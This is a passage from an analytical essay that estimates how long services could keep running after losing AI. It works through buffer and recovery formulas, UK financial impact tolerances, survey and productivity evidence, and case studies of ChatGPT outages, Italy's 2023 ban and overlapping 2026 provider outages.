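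The half-time rule holds only when recovery starts at once and proceeds steadily. Poulin and Kane, who reviewed 273 publications, point out that a system may deteriorate further after the initial loss, or stay degraded for a while before recovery begins. The next table shows how much this matters when the total recovery time is fixed at 30 days.

| How the missing capacity returns | Required buffer | When a buffer of 3,000 runs out |
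| --- | --- | --- |
| All at once on day 30 | 9,000 cases | Day 10 |
| Nothing for 10 days, then steadily | 6,000 cases | Day 10 |
| Steadily from the first day | 4,500 cases | Day 12.7 |
| Two-thirds over the first 10 days, the rest over the next 20 | 3,000 cases | It just lasts |

Even if two agencies both take 30 days to recover, one that can quickly bring back recently retired staff might survive those 30 days when one that has to advertise for new staff first would not.

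With a fixed rate of recovery r, the required buffer is g²/(2r), so it grows with the square of the shortfall g. If the staff could handle only 200 cases a day at first, the shortfall would double to 600 and take twice as long to close, so the required buffer would quadruple to 18,000.

Smaller losses of skill or staff also matter. If the starting capacity fell from 500 cases a day to 400, the required buffer would rise from 4,500 cases to 8,000. If having fewer experienced staff also slowed training, so that capacity grew by only eight cases a day, the buffer would rise further, to 10,000. The square law holds only if capacity grows at a fixed rate. If the agency could always replace the AI in 30 days, doubling the shortfall would only double the required buffer.

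Even if the agency survives, it isn't back to normal on day 30, because it still has a backlog of 4,500 cases. Staff who can decide exactly 800 cases a day will never clear it. If capacity kept growing by ten cases a day, they would need another 30 days. If the agency lost AI again during that period, much of its buffer would already be in use.

### Who sets the minimum

Where the law sets no minimum service level, someone has to choose one, and the choice can determine whether the agency appears to survive. Suppose the agency could automatically extend support for some existing tenants, so that it no longer had to decide all 800 cases a day. Staff can still decide 500 cases on the first day and ten more each day than the day before, and up to 3,000 cases can still wait.

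| Minimum per day | Required buffer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 500 cases | Survives |
| 700 | 2,000 cases | Survives |
| 750 | 3,125 cases | Fails on day 20 |
| 800 | 4,500 cases | Fails on day 12.7 |

Anyone who sets the minimum below about 745 will conclude that the agency survives, so a manager could get a reassuring result by reclassifying a few dozen cases a day. A published time to survive therefore means little unless the minimum and the buffer appear beside it.

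People may also disagree about what to count. Poulin and Kane distinguish measures of availability, productivity and quality. They suggest that operators may care most about availability, customers about productivity and the wider community about quality. For the agency, availability might be the share of its systems that work, productivity the number of cases it decides, and quality how long applicants wait or how often the decisions are right. The choice of measure can lead to different priorities for restoring a system, but researchers seldom justify their choice. One team studying water supplies said that it did "not want to enter the discussion" of which quality index was better.

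Aghazadeh Ardebili, Boscolo and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in Cyber-Physical Infrastructures*, asked 12 experts to help rank indicators for infrastructure that incorporates AI. Loss of function, recovery time and the minimum performance level after a disturbance ranked among the best. These are close to the formula's inputs, but the minimum performance level records only how far performance fell, and someone still has to decide how far is too far. The ranking criteria were also mostly practical, such as cost and the availability of data, so a high rank is weak evidence that an indicator predicts harm.

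A minimum can reasonably change during an outage, because the public might tolerate emergency arrangements for a week that it would not accept for a month. The agency might accept 650 decisions a day for the first ten days and insist on 800 after that. If its staff could make only 500 a day throughout, it would use up 1,500 cases of buffer in the first ten days and the rest in the next five, so its time to survive would be 15 days.

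Demand can fall too, which can make an outage look less harmful than it is. Poulin and Kane cite a study in which evacuations reduced the demand for water, which improved the system's measured performance in the short term but held back its long-term recovery. Likewise, if people gave up on applying to the housing agency because it was so slow, its backlog would grow more slowly, but some of the people it was supposed to help would go without that help. The minimum should therefore reflect how many people need the service, even if fewer of them apply.

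### When the AI keeps answering

So far, the agency has known immediately that its AI was gone. If the AI slows down, the agency can still count the cases the AI completes and add them to the remaining capacity. An AI that continues to decide 800 cases a day but gets more of them wrong is much harder to deal with.

Shelby's example is a lender whose credit model becomes less accurate as the lender starts serving a new group of customers. *FailureAtlas* (2026) calls such failures silent because the system reports success and passes every standard health check. They are underrepresented in incident records because nothing prompts anyone to log them.

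For the formula to work, capacity must include only decisions that are good enough. Suppose the agency's AI starts getting 150 of its 800 daily decisions wrong, and nobody notices for a week. Staff will have to redo those 1,050 cases, which take up part of the buffer even though they don't appear in any backlog. If the agency then switches the AI off, it has room for 1,950 more cases, which will last 6.5 days instead of the ten its managers would have expected.

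The problem is worse if nobody can tell which decisions were wrong, because the agency would then have to recheck all 5,600 from that week, and its buffer is only 3,000. Counted this way, the buffer ran out after 3.75 days, while every dashboard still looked normal. An AI that gets less than a fifth of its cases wrong could therefore exhaust the agency's margin sooner than one that stops working altogether. Even this estimate assumes that staff can undo a wrong decision later, which may not be true for a family that has lost its home.

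A week's delay in detection is realistic. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that detecting an unannounced shift in a model's output takes between 24 hours and several weeks. In March 2023, developers noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions differently and write code in another style. The change came to light through developer forums after about a week, and no monitoring alert had gone off.

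Providers can miss these problems too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding tool worse at various times between March 4 and April 20, 2026. Anthropic made the first deliberately and told users about it, but the second included a bug that made the tool forget its earlier reasoning. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't easily distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

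Something similar had happened the previous year. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that it had taken too long to notice faults that had affected Claude's answers since early August 2025. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on September 17.

More automated checks may not be enough. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines silent failures in a system that runs AI agents. All of the system's 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks passed during most of the incidents. The team found failures most productively when a person looked at the product as a user would, which they now do for 30 minutes a week. The evidence comes from a single system, and the researchers had selected failures that the tests missed. The team also set up an AI observer to criticize the previous day's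 output, and it found some real faults but had bugs of its own. An observer that runs on the same model as the service could also fail along with it.

*Human Resilience in the AI Era* proposes introducing controlled AI errors, then recording whether users notice and how long it takes to restore acceptable performance. The agency could use this experiment to estimate its own detection delay. It would also need to define in advance "how bad is too bad", as Shelby advises, because otherwise nobody can say when the AI failed. This is especially difficult with an outside provider's model, which may change without notice.

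The time to recover should also include the detection delay. If people take seven days to notice a fault and the provider then fixes it in two, the time to recover is nine days, even if the provider's incident report shows only two.

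## Estimating how long a sector could run without AI

The housing agency's time to survive was easy to calculate because the example supplied the numbers. For a real sector, someone has to find out how long the service could stop completely before the harm became unacceptable, and how much of the necessary work people could still do without AI. Call the first W, in days, and the second k, a share between zero and one. A service that stops completely falls behind by a full day's work every day. A service that can still do a share k falls behind by only 1 − k, so it lasts

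T = W / (1 − k).

This is the earlier formula with the buffer measured in days of work. The agency's 3,000 cases equal 3.75 days of work, and its staff can handle 62.5% of the daily load, which again gives ten days.

Rules that already exist in British finance can supply a rough W. Surveys, productivity studies and planned tests are ways to estimate k.

### Limits that regulators already require

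British financial firms must express their impact tolerances in time. Under the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), a joint statement by the UK's financial regulators, a firm can set a tolerance of, for example, two days or the end of the working day, and add other measures such as the number of interrupted transactions. By March 31, 2022, when the rules took effect, banks, insurers, payment companies and other covered firms had to identify their important services and set a tolerance for each. They had until March 31, 2025, to map the people, technology and suppliers behind each service and test whether they could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios.

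A tolerance applies to the whole service that customers receive, whereas the recovery targets that many firms set for themselves are typically goals for getting a system running again. A firm can choose a recovery target by weighing the cost of a faster repair against lost business, but when it sets a tolerance it must also consider harm to customers and the financial system. Suppose a bank meets its target of restarting its payment server within four hours, but then needs three days to reconcile accounts before anyone can pay their rent. If its tolerance was two days, the bank has exceeded it despite meeting the target.

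The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed firms' self-assessments a year after the 2025 deadline. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reports good progress, but says many firms would find it hard to stay within their tolerances after a severe cyberattack or a major outage at an outside provider. The sudden loss of an AI provider would be an outage of that kind. According to Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026), a law firm's summary of the findings, some firms had concentrated on their computer systems and mapped their outside suppliers incompletely. Others stated that they could recover from any scenario, without evidence that they had tested this sufficiently. A firm's assurance that it would stay within its tolerance is therefore weak evidence without test results.

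Even a well-tested tolerance gives only W, and survival time also depends on how much of the AI's work can be done without it. If a bank can tolerate two days without payments and loses the AI that checks them, it lasts two days with no fallback, four days if staff can check half of the payments, and 20 days if they can check 90%.

Tolerances may also be a poor guide to W. Firms set their own tolerances, and a generous one is easier to meet. The regulators expected firms with different customers to set different tolerances for similar services, so there may be no single number for a sector. Firms also have to consider several of their own services failing together, but their tolerances may not account for other firms failing at the same time. A customer whose bank is down can usually pay with a card from another bank. If every bank lost its AI in the same week, that option might disappear,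 and harm could become intolerable sooner than any one bank's tolerance suggests.

### Asking firms what they could still do

Disaster researchers have estimated k for electricity, water and gas by asking firms. Kajitani and Tatano (2009), in *Estimation of Lifeline Resiliency Factors Based on Surveys of Japanese Industries*, surveyed 1,080 firms in two prefectures where scientists expected a major earthquake. Each firm estimated its output under every combination of the three losses, choosing from 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% or writing in its own figure. Firms were to assume no other problems, such as damaged roads or injured staff. Kajitani and Tatano also asked how long each firm could stop completely without an economic loss, for instance from cancelled orders.

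| Firms | Output kept without electricity | Without water | Without gas | Tolerable complete stoppage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All manufacturers | 6% | 53% | 76% | 6.4 days |
| All other firms | 37% | 59% | 71% | 4.2 days |
| Finance and insurance | 45% | 76% | 78% | 2.7 days |
| Medical services | 40% | 51% | 66% | 2.9 days |

The answers to the two questions give both parts of the formula. An average finance firm that lost electricity would last about 2.7 / (1 − 0.45) = 4.9 days. But W here reflects only commercial losses. A clinic could perhaps postpone three days of appointments without losing income, even as some of its patients got sicker.

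The estimates also depend on who makes them. Kajitani and Tatano compare their results with an American study from 1991, in which experts judged that finance, insurance and real estate would keep only 10% of their output without electricity. With that figure, the finance firm would last three days instead of 4.9. For transport, the experts were more optimistic than the Japanese firms, estimating 70% rather than 37%. Both sets of answers could be right, since the countries and dates differ, but gaps this large are a reason to distrust any single survey. In the Japanese survey, only 18% of the manufacturers and 12% of the other firms replied, and those firms may have been unusually well prepared.

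It would be worth asking about AI, as the survey did about electricity, how much output firms expect to keep both with and without backups. Among firms outside manufacturing, 24 with generators expected to keep 61% of output with them and 25% without, though the generators covered on average only 36% of their daily electricity use. The firms presumably planned to use the scarce power where it mattered most, and an organization with a small AI model on its own computers might ration its use in the same way. Asking for both figures also shows how much of the expected output depends on a backup that may not work.

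Losing several supplies at once reduces output more than losing one. Among the 151 firms outside manufacturing that answered for every combination, output fell to 30% without electricity and to 15% without all three supplies. In *Estimation of Resiliency Factor of Non-Industrial Sectors under Multiple Lifeline Disruptions*, Kajitani, Tatano and colleagues also asked about losing communications, which is probably closer to losing AI than losing gas is.

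Asking a few analysts is easier than surveying a thousand firms. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler et al., 2021) models how COVID-19 shutdowns would spread through the British economy. For the paper, analysts at the research company IHS Markit assessed whether each industry could continue production without a given input for two months. They rated 477 inputs as critical, 365 as important but not critical, and 2,338 as neither. Information technology services were critical to 16 of the 55 industries and important to another 13.

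Pichler and colleagues found that their model became much more pessimistic if they treated every input as critical. Treating every sector that uses AI as dependent on it is the same mistake. The ratings could help a government decide which sectors to examine first, but they are too coarse to estimate a time to survive. A single analyst rated almost every industry, and a "critical" rating does not show whether production would stop on the first day or the fiftieth. The "important" rating is also ambiguous. In one version of the model, running out of an important input halves production, and in another it has no effect.

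A survey about AI should therefore ask for percentages at several dates. One possible wording is:

> Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a busy Monday your organization loses all advanced AI, and nobody knows when it will return. You still have electricity, the internet, ordinary software and your current staff. What percentage of the work your users need could you complete to your normal standard on the first day, on the seventh day and on the thirtieth day?

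Respondents should give a low, a middle and a high figure for each date, first with their fallbacks and then without them. They should also say when their staff last worked without AI and for how long. Kajitani and Tatano asked about tolerable stoppages only after firms had reported their inventories, operating hours and delivery times, so that respondents had the relevant facts in mind. For AI, those facts would include how many people did the work before the organization adopted AI, and how many of them still work there.

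People may skew their answers in either direction. A bank that wants to satisfy its regulator has reason to say it would cope, while a company that opposes restrictions on AI has reason to say it would collapse, much as BASF's head did about Russian gas. As in the factory example, small errors matter most when the fallback is good. With a W of two days, raising k from 90% to 95% adds 20 days to the estimate.

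### From productivity gains to losses

Productivity studies rely less on opinion, because researchers can measure what people produce before and after they get AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes to code), but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

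The gains shrink because people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for human effort at these stages, so extra code achieves little unless the people doing this work can keep up. Even the 30% may overstate what users gained, because the total use of newly launched apps did not rise in four large app marketplaces.

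If removing AI simply reversed these effects, developers would keep 36% of their commits (1/2.8) and 77% of their releases (1/1.3). The release figure is the better guide to k because users need working software. A study that measured only coding activity would make the sector look far more fragile.

But the reversal works only if the firm still has the staff and skills it had before. In a hypothetical firm, 50 people write features and another 50 review them, each handling one a week, so the firm ships 50 features a week. AI then makes each writer four times as fast, and the firm moves 30 writers to reviewing. The remaining 20 writers now produce 80 features a week, the 80 reviewers check them, and output has risen by 60%.

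If the firm now loses AI, its 20 writers can produce only 20 features a week. Output falls by 75%, twice the 37.5% drop that would undo the gain from adoption. To get back to 50 features a week, the firm needs 30 reviewers to return to writing, and they must still be able to do it. If it had laid people off instead of moving them to review, it would first have to hire replacements.

Losing AI causes a large loss for a firm that has reorganized around the stage AI sped up, because other stages substitute poorly for it. The same poor substitution had kept the gain from AI small. The work may also have changed. In the GitHub data, adopters changed about 17 times as many lines of code as before, so developers who lost AI might have to maintain a lot of code that nobody on their team had written.

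So an estimate of k from adoption data is likely to be too high, and the error will probably grow as firms reorganize and people forget. Staffing records can correct part of it. Demirer and colleagues caution that AI use is most advanced in software, so applying the GitHub figures to other sectors would add another error.

### Working without AI on purpose

A planned test measures k directly by having a team do its normal work without AI while someone records how much it completes and how well. Fortune reported that in 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a similar test in which 16 experienced software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. Tasks took between 2% and 39% longer with AI, according to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. On that evidence, giving up AI would not have slowed these developers down.

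When METR ran its study again with newer tools, it concluded that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI, and also because it had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50 (METR, 2026). METR did collect data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, so The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates the problem by describing it as a failure to repeat the study at all. But according to Dubach, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

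In the tasks that remained, AI cut the time needed by an estimated 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, though neither result clearly differed from zero. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that developers without AI would still do 82% to 96% as much work. METR thinks the true benefit of AI is probably larger. The missing tasks are presumably the ones where AI helps most, so the experiment understates how much developers would lose without it. But people who refuse to work without AI might still manage to in an emergency.

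For software development, candidate values for k range from 36% (commits) to 96% (METR's new recruits). A software service that can stop for two days could therefore run without AI for three to 50 days, depending on which value is used.

A workplace test could avoid some of METR's problems. An employer can choose teams at random and have them do whatever work comes in, so that nobody holds back the hard tasks. It should also record refusals as an outcome, since they are evidence of what would happen in a real loss of AI. Other biases are harder to remove. A team that knows the test will end on Friday may work unusually hard or postpone difficult cases, and it can ask for help from colleagues who still have AI. Most of these effects would make the estimate of k too high.

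A full test might be too dangerous in a hospital or a power station. American nuclear regulation shows how to estimate survival time without one. The eCFR's *Loss of all alternating current power*, in its July 2026 text, requires each light-water reactor to withstand a station blackout for a specified time. A station blackout is the loss of both the outside power supply and the plant's emergency generators. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, warns that the reactor core could be damaged if a blackout lasts longer than the plant's other cooling systems can cope.

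Nobody has to black out a working reactor. The operator calculates how long batteries, cooling water and compressed air would last, and tests only parts of the answer. If the plan relies on an alternative power source, for example, a test has to show how quickly staff can start and connect it. The NRC's *Station Blackout* (1988), a guide to meeting the rule, contains several ideas that would suit AI:

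- The required time is separate from the plant's actual time. The guide sets the requirement at two to 16 hours, depending partly on how long outside power would probably take to return. A plant that falls well short may have to add equipment.
- The calculation starts from a demanding situation, with the reactor at full power for at least the previous 100 days. An AI test in a quiet week in August would be much less informative than one in a busy week.
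- Operators may count actions that stretch the batteries, such as switching off nonessential equipment, only if they can show that staff would carry them out in time. A bank that plans to call back retired staff could have to phone them and see how many come.
- The operator judges its generators on their last 20, 50 and 100 starts. One successful day without AI would be thin evidence by comparison.

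A hospital could do the same by timing how long it takes to call in extra staff, measuring how many scans they read in a day without AI, and calculating the rest. The accuracy of the result depends on the assumptions behind it, but other people can inspect those assumptions.

### A worked estimate for payment checks

Suppose British banks use AI to review payments that older software has flagged as suspicious, and they hold each payment until the review is finished. A regulator wants to know how long the banks could keep up after losing all advanced AI. The figures below are invented.

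The regulator starts with the banks' impact tolerances, which allow a complete stop of two days. W is therefore two days, which would also be the time to survive if the banks had no fallback.

Next it sends out the survey. The typical bank says it could do 60% of the reviews on the first day, 80% for the rest of the first week as staff get organized, and 90% after that, once former reviewers return. The backlog reaches 0.4 days of work after one day and 1.6 after seven. It then grows by 0.1 a day and reaches two days of work on day 11.

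Staffing records lead to a shorter estimate. Before AI, 1,000 reviewers cleared 100,000 payments a day. Now 600 reviewers clear 120,000 with AI. At the old pace they could clear 60,000, or 50% of what customers need, so the banks would last four days. The current reviewers may be slower than the old pace if they have never worked without AI.

Finally, the regulator has each bank randomly choose some teams to work without AI for five days in a busy week. The AI keeps running where reviewers cannot see it, so that a supervisor can stop any fraudulent payments they miss and count their errors. The teams complete 70% of their reviews to the normal standard on each of the first two days and 60% on each of the next three. By the end of the test, the backlog would be 1.8 days of work. If the pace stayed at 60%, the banks would reach the limit of the backlog they can handle half a day later.

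| Basis of the estimate | Share of reviews completed | Time to survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tolerance alone | 0% | 2 days |
| Staffing records | 50% | 4 days |
| Five-day test | 70%, then 60% | 5.5 days |
| Survey | 60%, then 80%, then 90% | 11 days |

A reasonable range to publish would be 4 to 5.5 days. The two-day figure leaves out reviewers who demonstrably exist, and the 11-day figure depends on former staff whom nobody has yet called. Following the nuclear guide, the regulator could raise the upper end once the banks had shown that these former staff would come and that several banks were not counting on the same people. If the banks later got through a real five-day loss of all AI, the lower end would rise to five days.

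The range still depends on the tolerance. If the regulator let customers wait only one day, the estimate would be two days from the staffing records and three from the test. Changing the tolerance this way affects the estimate more than switching between the two methods does.

An average can also hide the banks that would fail first. Suppose the banks that handle half of the payments could do 90% of their reviews without AI, and the rest could do 30%. The average of 60% gives an estimate of five days, but the first group would last 20 days and the second less than three. Half of all payments would therefore be beyond the tolerance by the end of the third day. The regulator would learn more by calculating each bank's time separately and adding up how many payments would still be within the tolerance on each day.

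## What AI outages, bans and withdrawals have shown

An unplanned loss of AI avoids some of the problems with surveys and planned tests. Nobody can decline to take part or save the hard cases for afterwards, and nobody knows when the AI will return. Researchers have treated several such losses as natural experiments. They compared people who lost AI with similar people who kept it, or compared the period of the loss with ordinary days before it. Most AI outages last only a few hours, which limits what they can show about time to survive.

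### What a short outage can show

Suppose the housing agency loses its AI for three hours of an eight-hour working day. It falls behind by about 112 cases, less than 4% of its 3,000-case buffer. When the AI returns, the agency knows only that its time to survive is more than three hours. The observation is censored, so an agency that could last one day would have got the same result as one that could last 100 days.

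More outages of the same length add little information. If the agency clears its backlog each time, 50 three-hour outages still show only that it can last more than three hours. Statisticians can combine censored observations with actual failures to estimate how long services usually last, but without any failures, the data can't show what would happen in an outage longer than the longest one observed.

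The agency can learn more by counting cases. During those three hours, 300 cases were due and staff decided about 188 of them, or 62.5%. At that pace, the agency would last ten days. Three hours of data is weak evidence for a ten-day estimate, but it gives the agency an estimate as well as a lower limit.

Even the lower limit holds only if the AI was completely unavailable. Providers' status pages often report "elevated errors", meaning that some requests failed while others went through. Staff who could retry or switch to another model did not have to work without AI for the whole outage.

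The reason an outage or ban ended also matters. How long a provider takes to repair its servers doesn't depend on how well a particular customer is coping. But if a government lifted a ban because services were about to fail, the record would not include the failures that a longer ban would have caused.

### Share trading during ChatGPT outages

Some of the earliest measurements come from the stock market, where researchers can compare trading during an outage with trading at other times. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied eight ChatGPT outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023 and found that trading volume fell significantly. The outages lasted between 18 minutes and four hours, with an average of about two hours, and volume fell by roughly 10%, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. The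 drop was larger for companies with news that day, and among institutional investors compared with private ones.

Trading volume did not fall markedly until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place trades. They may have had half an hour's worth of finished analysis to act on, which would be a small buffer. The shortest outage lasted less than 30 minutes, so it could hardly have shown an effect.

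Whether the market "failed" depends on the minimum volume chosen. If the minimum is 95% of normal volume, the market survived for about half an hour. A minimum of 80% gives eight censored observations, which ended before the market failed, and the longest lasted about four hours.

Private investors reacted somewhat less to ChatGPT outages. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day over the previous five trading days. During the outages, private investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower and their number of trades 6.3% lower. Some of them may have switched to other AI tools, so losing all of these tools could have had a larger effect.

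Less trading may not have been a bad thing. During these outages, share price volatility fell by 9% and trading became slightly cheaper. According to He's paper, ChatGPT makes prices more volatile by giving many investors similar ideas at the same time, so they overreact together. Cheng and colleagues, however, found that trading with AI made share prices more informative in the long run. A fall in activity is therefore weak evidence that service got worse.

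These results are also dated. ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 700 million by mid-2025, so the same outage would now affect far more people.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned about four weeks later. Some Italian programmers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) examined whether their work suffered. It followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, comparing four working days in the week before the ban with four in the week after it began.

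The ban had no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something during the first two working days, but this gain soon shrank. One possible reason for the gain is that they had been losing more time to ChatGPT's faulty answers than they saved with its good ones, which is plausible for the models of early 2023.

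Routine maintenance did decline. On an average day, 1.4% of the users closed an issue (a reported bug or task). The ban reduced that share by 0.45 percentage points, or about a third.

Many people could get around the ban. Over the following days, Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped, and so did use of the anonymity network Tor. Italians could also still use Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI. A determined programmer could probably have replaced ChatGPT within an hour, so the ban is better evidence about switching to another AI tool than about working without AI.

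Over a longer period, the losses were clearer. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, by 6.4%. Skill acquisition, measured by use of new programming languages, fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, developers reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more.

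Novices' productivity depended most on ChatGPT in this study, which conflicts with the four-day result. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few because software goes through repeated cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. That is a good reason to prefer the longer study for estimating time to survive. But the two studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output, so the difference in length may not fully explain the conflicting results.

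If output fell by 6.4%, developers could still do about 94% of their work. A software service that could stop completely for two days would then have lasted

2 / 0.064 = 31 days,

slightly longer than the ban. However, the 6.4% is an average over all the developers in the study, including any who had never used ChatGPT. Suppose that only a quarter of them relied on it and the rest lost nothing. The ones who relied on it would have lost about 26% of their output, and a service staffed entirely by such people would have lasted only eight days. The quarter is my assumption, but the calculation shows why a small effect in 2023 is not reassuring about a workforce in which almost everyone uses AI.

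Investors seem to have expected some damage. Bertomeu and colleagues found that during the ban, shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did worse than those of less exposed companies. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect over many years and the possibility that a ban will last or spread, so they can fall even if no company's service has got noticeably worse.

### Ten people who gave up language models

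The Italian developers lost one chatbot, while the participants in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) agreed to give up all services based on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, for four consecutive working days. The researchers recruited 11 frequent users in South Korea and excluded one who had not followed the rules. Of the ten they analyzed, six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher.

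The participants kept diaries and gave interviews afterwards. Their responses fit the terms used for the housing agency surprisingly well:

- They asked other people for help or went back to ordinary web searches, which served as fallback capacity. Many found it embarrassing to ask, though two said that people had been more helpful than the AI.
- They postponed tasks until the study was over, using their unfinished work as a buffer. One admitted, "I've been putting things off."
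- They accepted lower standards. A graduate student stopped trying to write perfect English in messages to a professor.

Some also adjusted their schedules or worked overtime, and some dropped tasks. Some of these responses can last longer than others. People can keep searching the web for months, but postponed work accumulates, and someone who works late every evening may not be able to keep doing so.

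Participants often underestimated how long their work would take without AI. Managers who have not recently worked without AI may make the same mistake when answering the surveys described earlier. If so, their estimates of fallback capacity will be too high.

The study did not measure how much work people completed, so it can't provide a value for k. It also probably missed some of the people who would have struggled most. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, much like the developers who avoided METR's experiment. Participants could also leave whenever they felt unable to continue. In a larger study with this rule, researchers should count people who leave because they can't cope as failures, not as censored observations.

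### Outages in 2026 that lasted for hours

AI providers publish figures for how often their services are available. In September 2026, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reported that over 90 days ChatGPT had been available 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4%, which means about eight hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude. For time to survive, the total matters less than how the hours are distributed. Thirteen one-hour outages would probably be a nuisance for the housing agency, but it would learn more about its margin from a single 13-hour outage.

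Some incidents lasted most of a working day. On July 23, 2026, failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT and other OpenAI services for some users. OpenAI (2026) dates the problems from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time, almost seven hours. Services began to recover at 11:16 a.m., but then the provider's automatic protection against attacks caused a second wave of disruption. A business that sent its extra staff home after the first recovery would have been short-staffed again that afternoon.

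Incident records can also overstate how long customers went without AI. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) gives a duration of nine hours and 46 minutes for a network problem that affected two Claude models on March 26 and 27. The error rate had returned to normal nearly three hours before Anthropic declared the incident mitigated. For a customer who coped throughout, the time until the error rate returned to normal is the lower limit on time to survive, and even that assumes the AI was unusable until then.

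### Three providers in trouble at once

An organization with accounts at several AI providers can usually switch when one fails. Switching was much harder on September 3, 2026, when Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems on the same morning in the United States. Grok comes from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of Pacific time.

| Service | Problems began | Service restored | Provider's explanation |
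| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at a computing center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 14:43 | First fix at 15:17, resolved at 16:55 | A routing error |

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the starting times for Claude and Grok, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) gives the end of Claude's problems. Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026) puts Grok's outage at three hours and 37 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports OpenAI's routing error, the first fix and the period of errors that followed. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* gives the final time.

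A firm that switched from Claude to ChatGPT as soon as Claude failed would have had 80 minutes before ChatGPT also began having problems. All three services had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, until OpenAI's first fix. If OpenAI's later errors started immediately after that fix, the overlap could have lasted up to 93 minutes, until Claude recovered.

But these losses were partial. OpenAI's problems affected only some users, and the Claude notice listed three models, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Users also complained about Google's Gemini that morning, but Google did not acknowledge an incident. Recovery was also a little uneven. OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex remotely might have to pair their phones again.

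Some industry analysts concluded from the timing that the providers must share a hidden dependency. This is plausible for Claude and Grok, because SpaceX had rented one of its data centers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month after struggling to use it for Grok (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). The company apologized to unnamed "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage (Engadget, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed.

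There is less reason to connect OpenAI's routing error with Memphis. Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, which many websites depend on, reported no major incident that could explain all the failures. Info-Tech Research Group therefore describes the event as "overlapping outages, not one common outage", but allows that later reports could change this.

Coincidence alone is still a somewhat unconvincing explanation for the overlap. If ChatGPT's eight hours of downtime and Claude's 13 had fallen at random over the 90 days, they would have overlapped for about three minutes. If all the downtime had fallen within twelve busy hours on weekdays, the expected overlap would be about eight minutes. The actual overlap was at least 34 minutes. But even if the outages were connected, shared equipment may not be the cause, because people who lose one AI service may rush to another and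 overload it. One morning is too little evidence to choose between these explanations or to say how often such failures will recur.

The cause made little difference that morning to an organization trying to keep working. Its time to survive depends on how much work it completed, but the status pages record only what happened to the AI services. The outages are therefore censored observations only for organizations that can confirm they lost AI and kept their service above the minimum.

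### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's order of June 12, 2026, which Perez describes, led to a much longer loss. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day, so customers had almost no time to prepare.

The withdrawal is weak evidence of how long organizations can manage without AI, although the 19 days until Anthropic fully restored the models would give a censored observation far longer than any of the outages. Every customer had managed without the models until three days before the withdrawal, and few organizations could have dismissed staff, forgotten old procedures or rebuilt their work around the new models in that time. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models also remained available.

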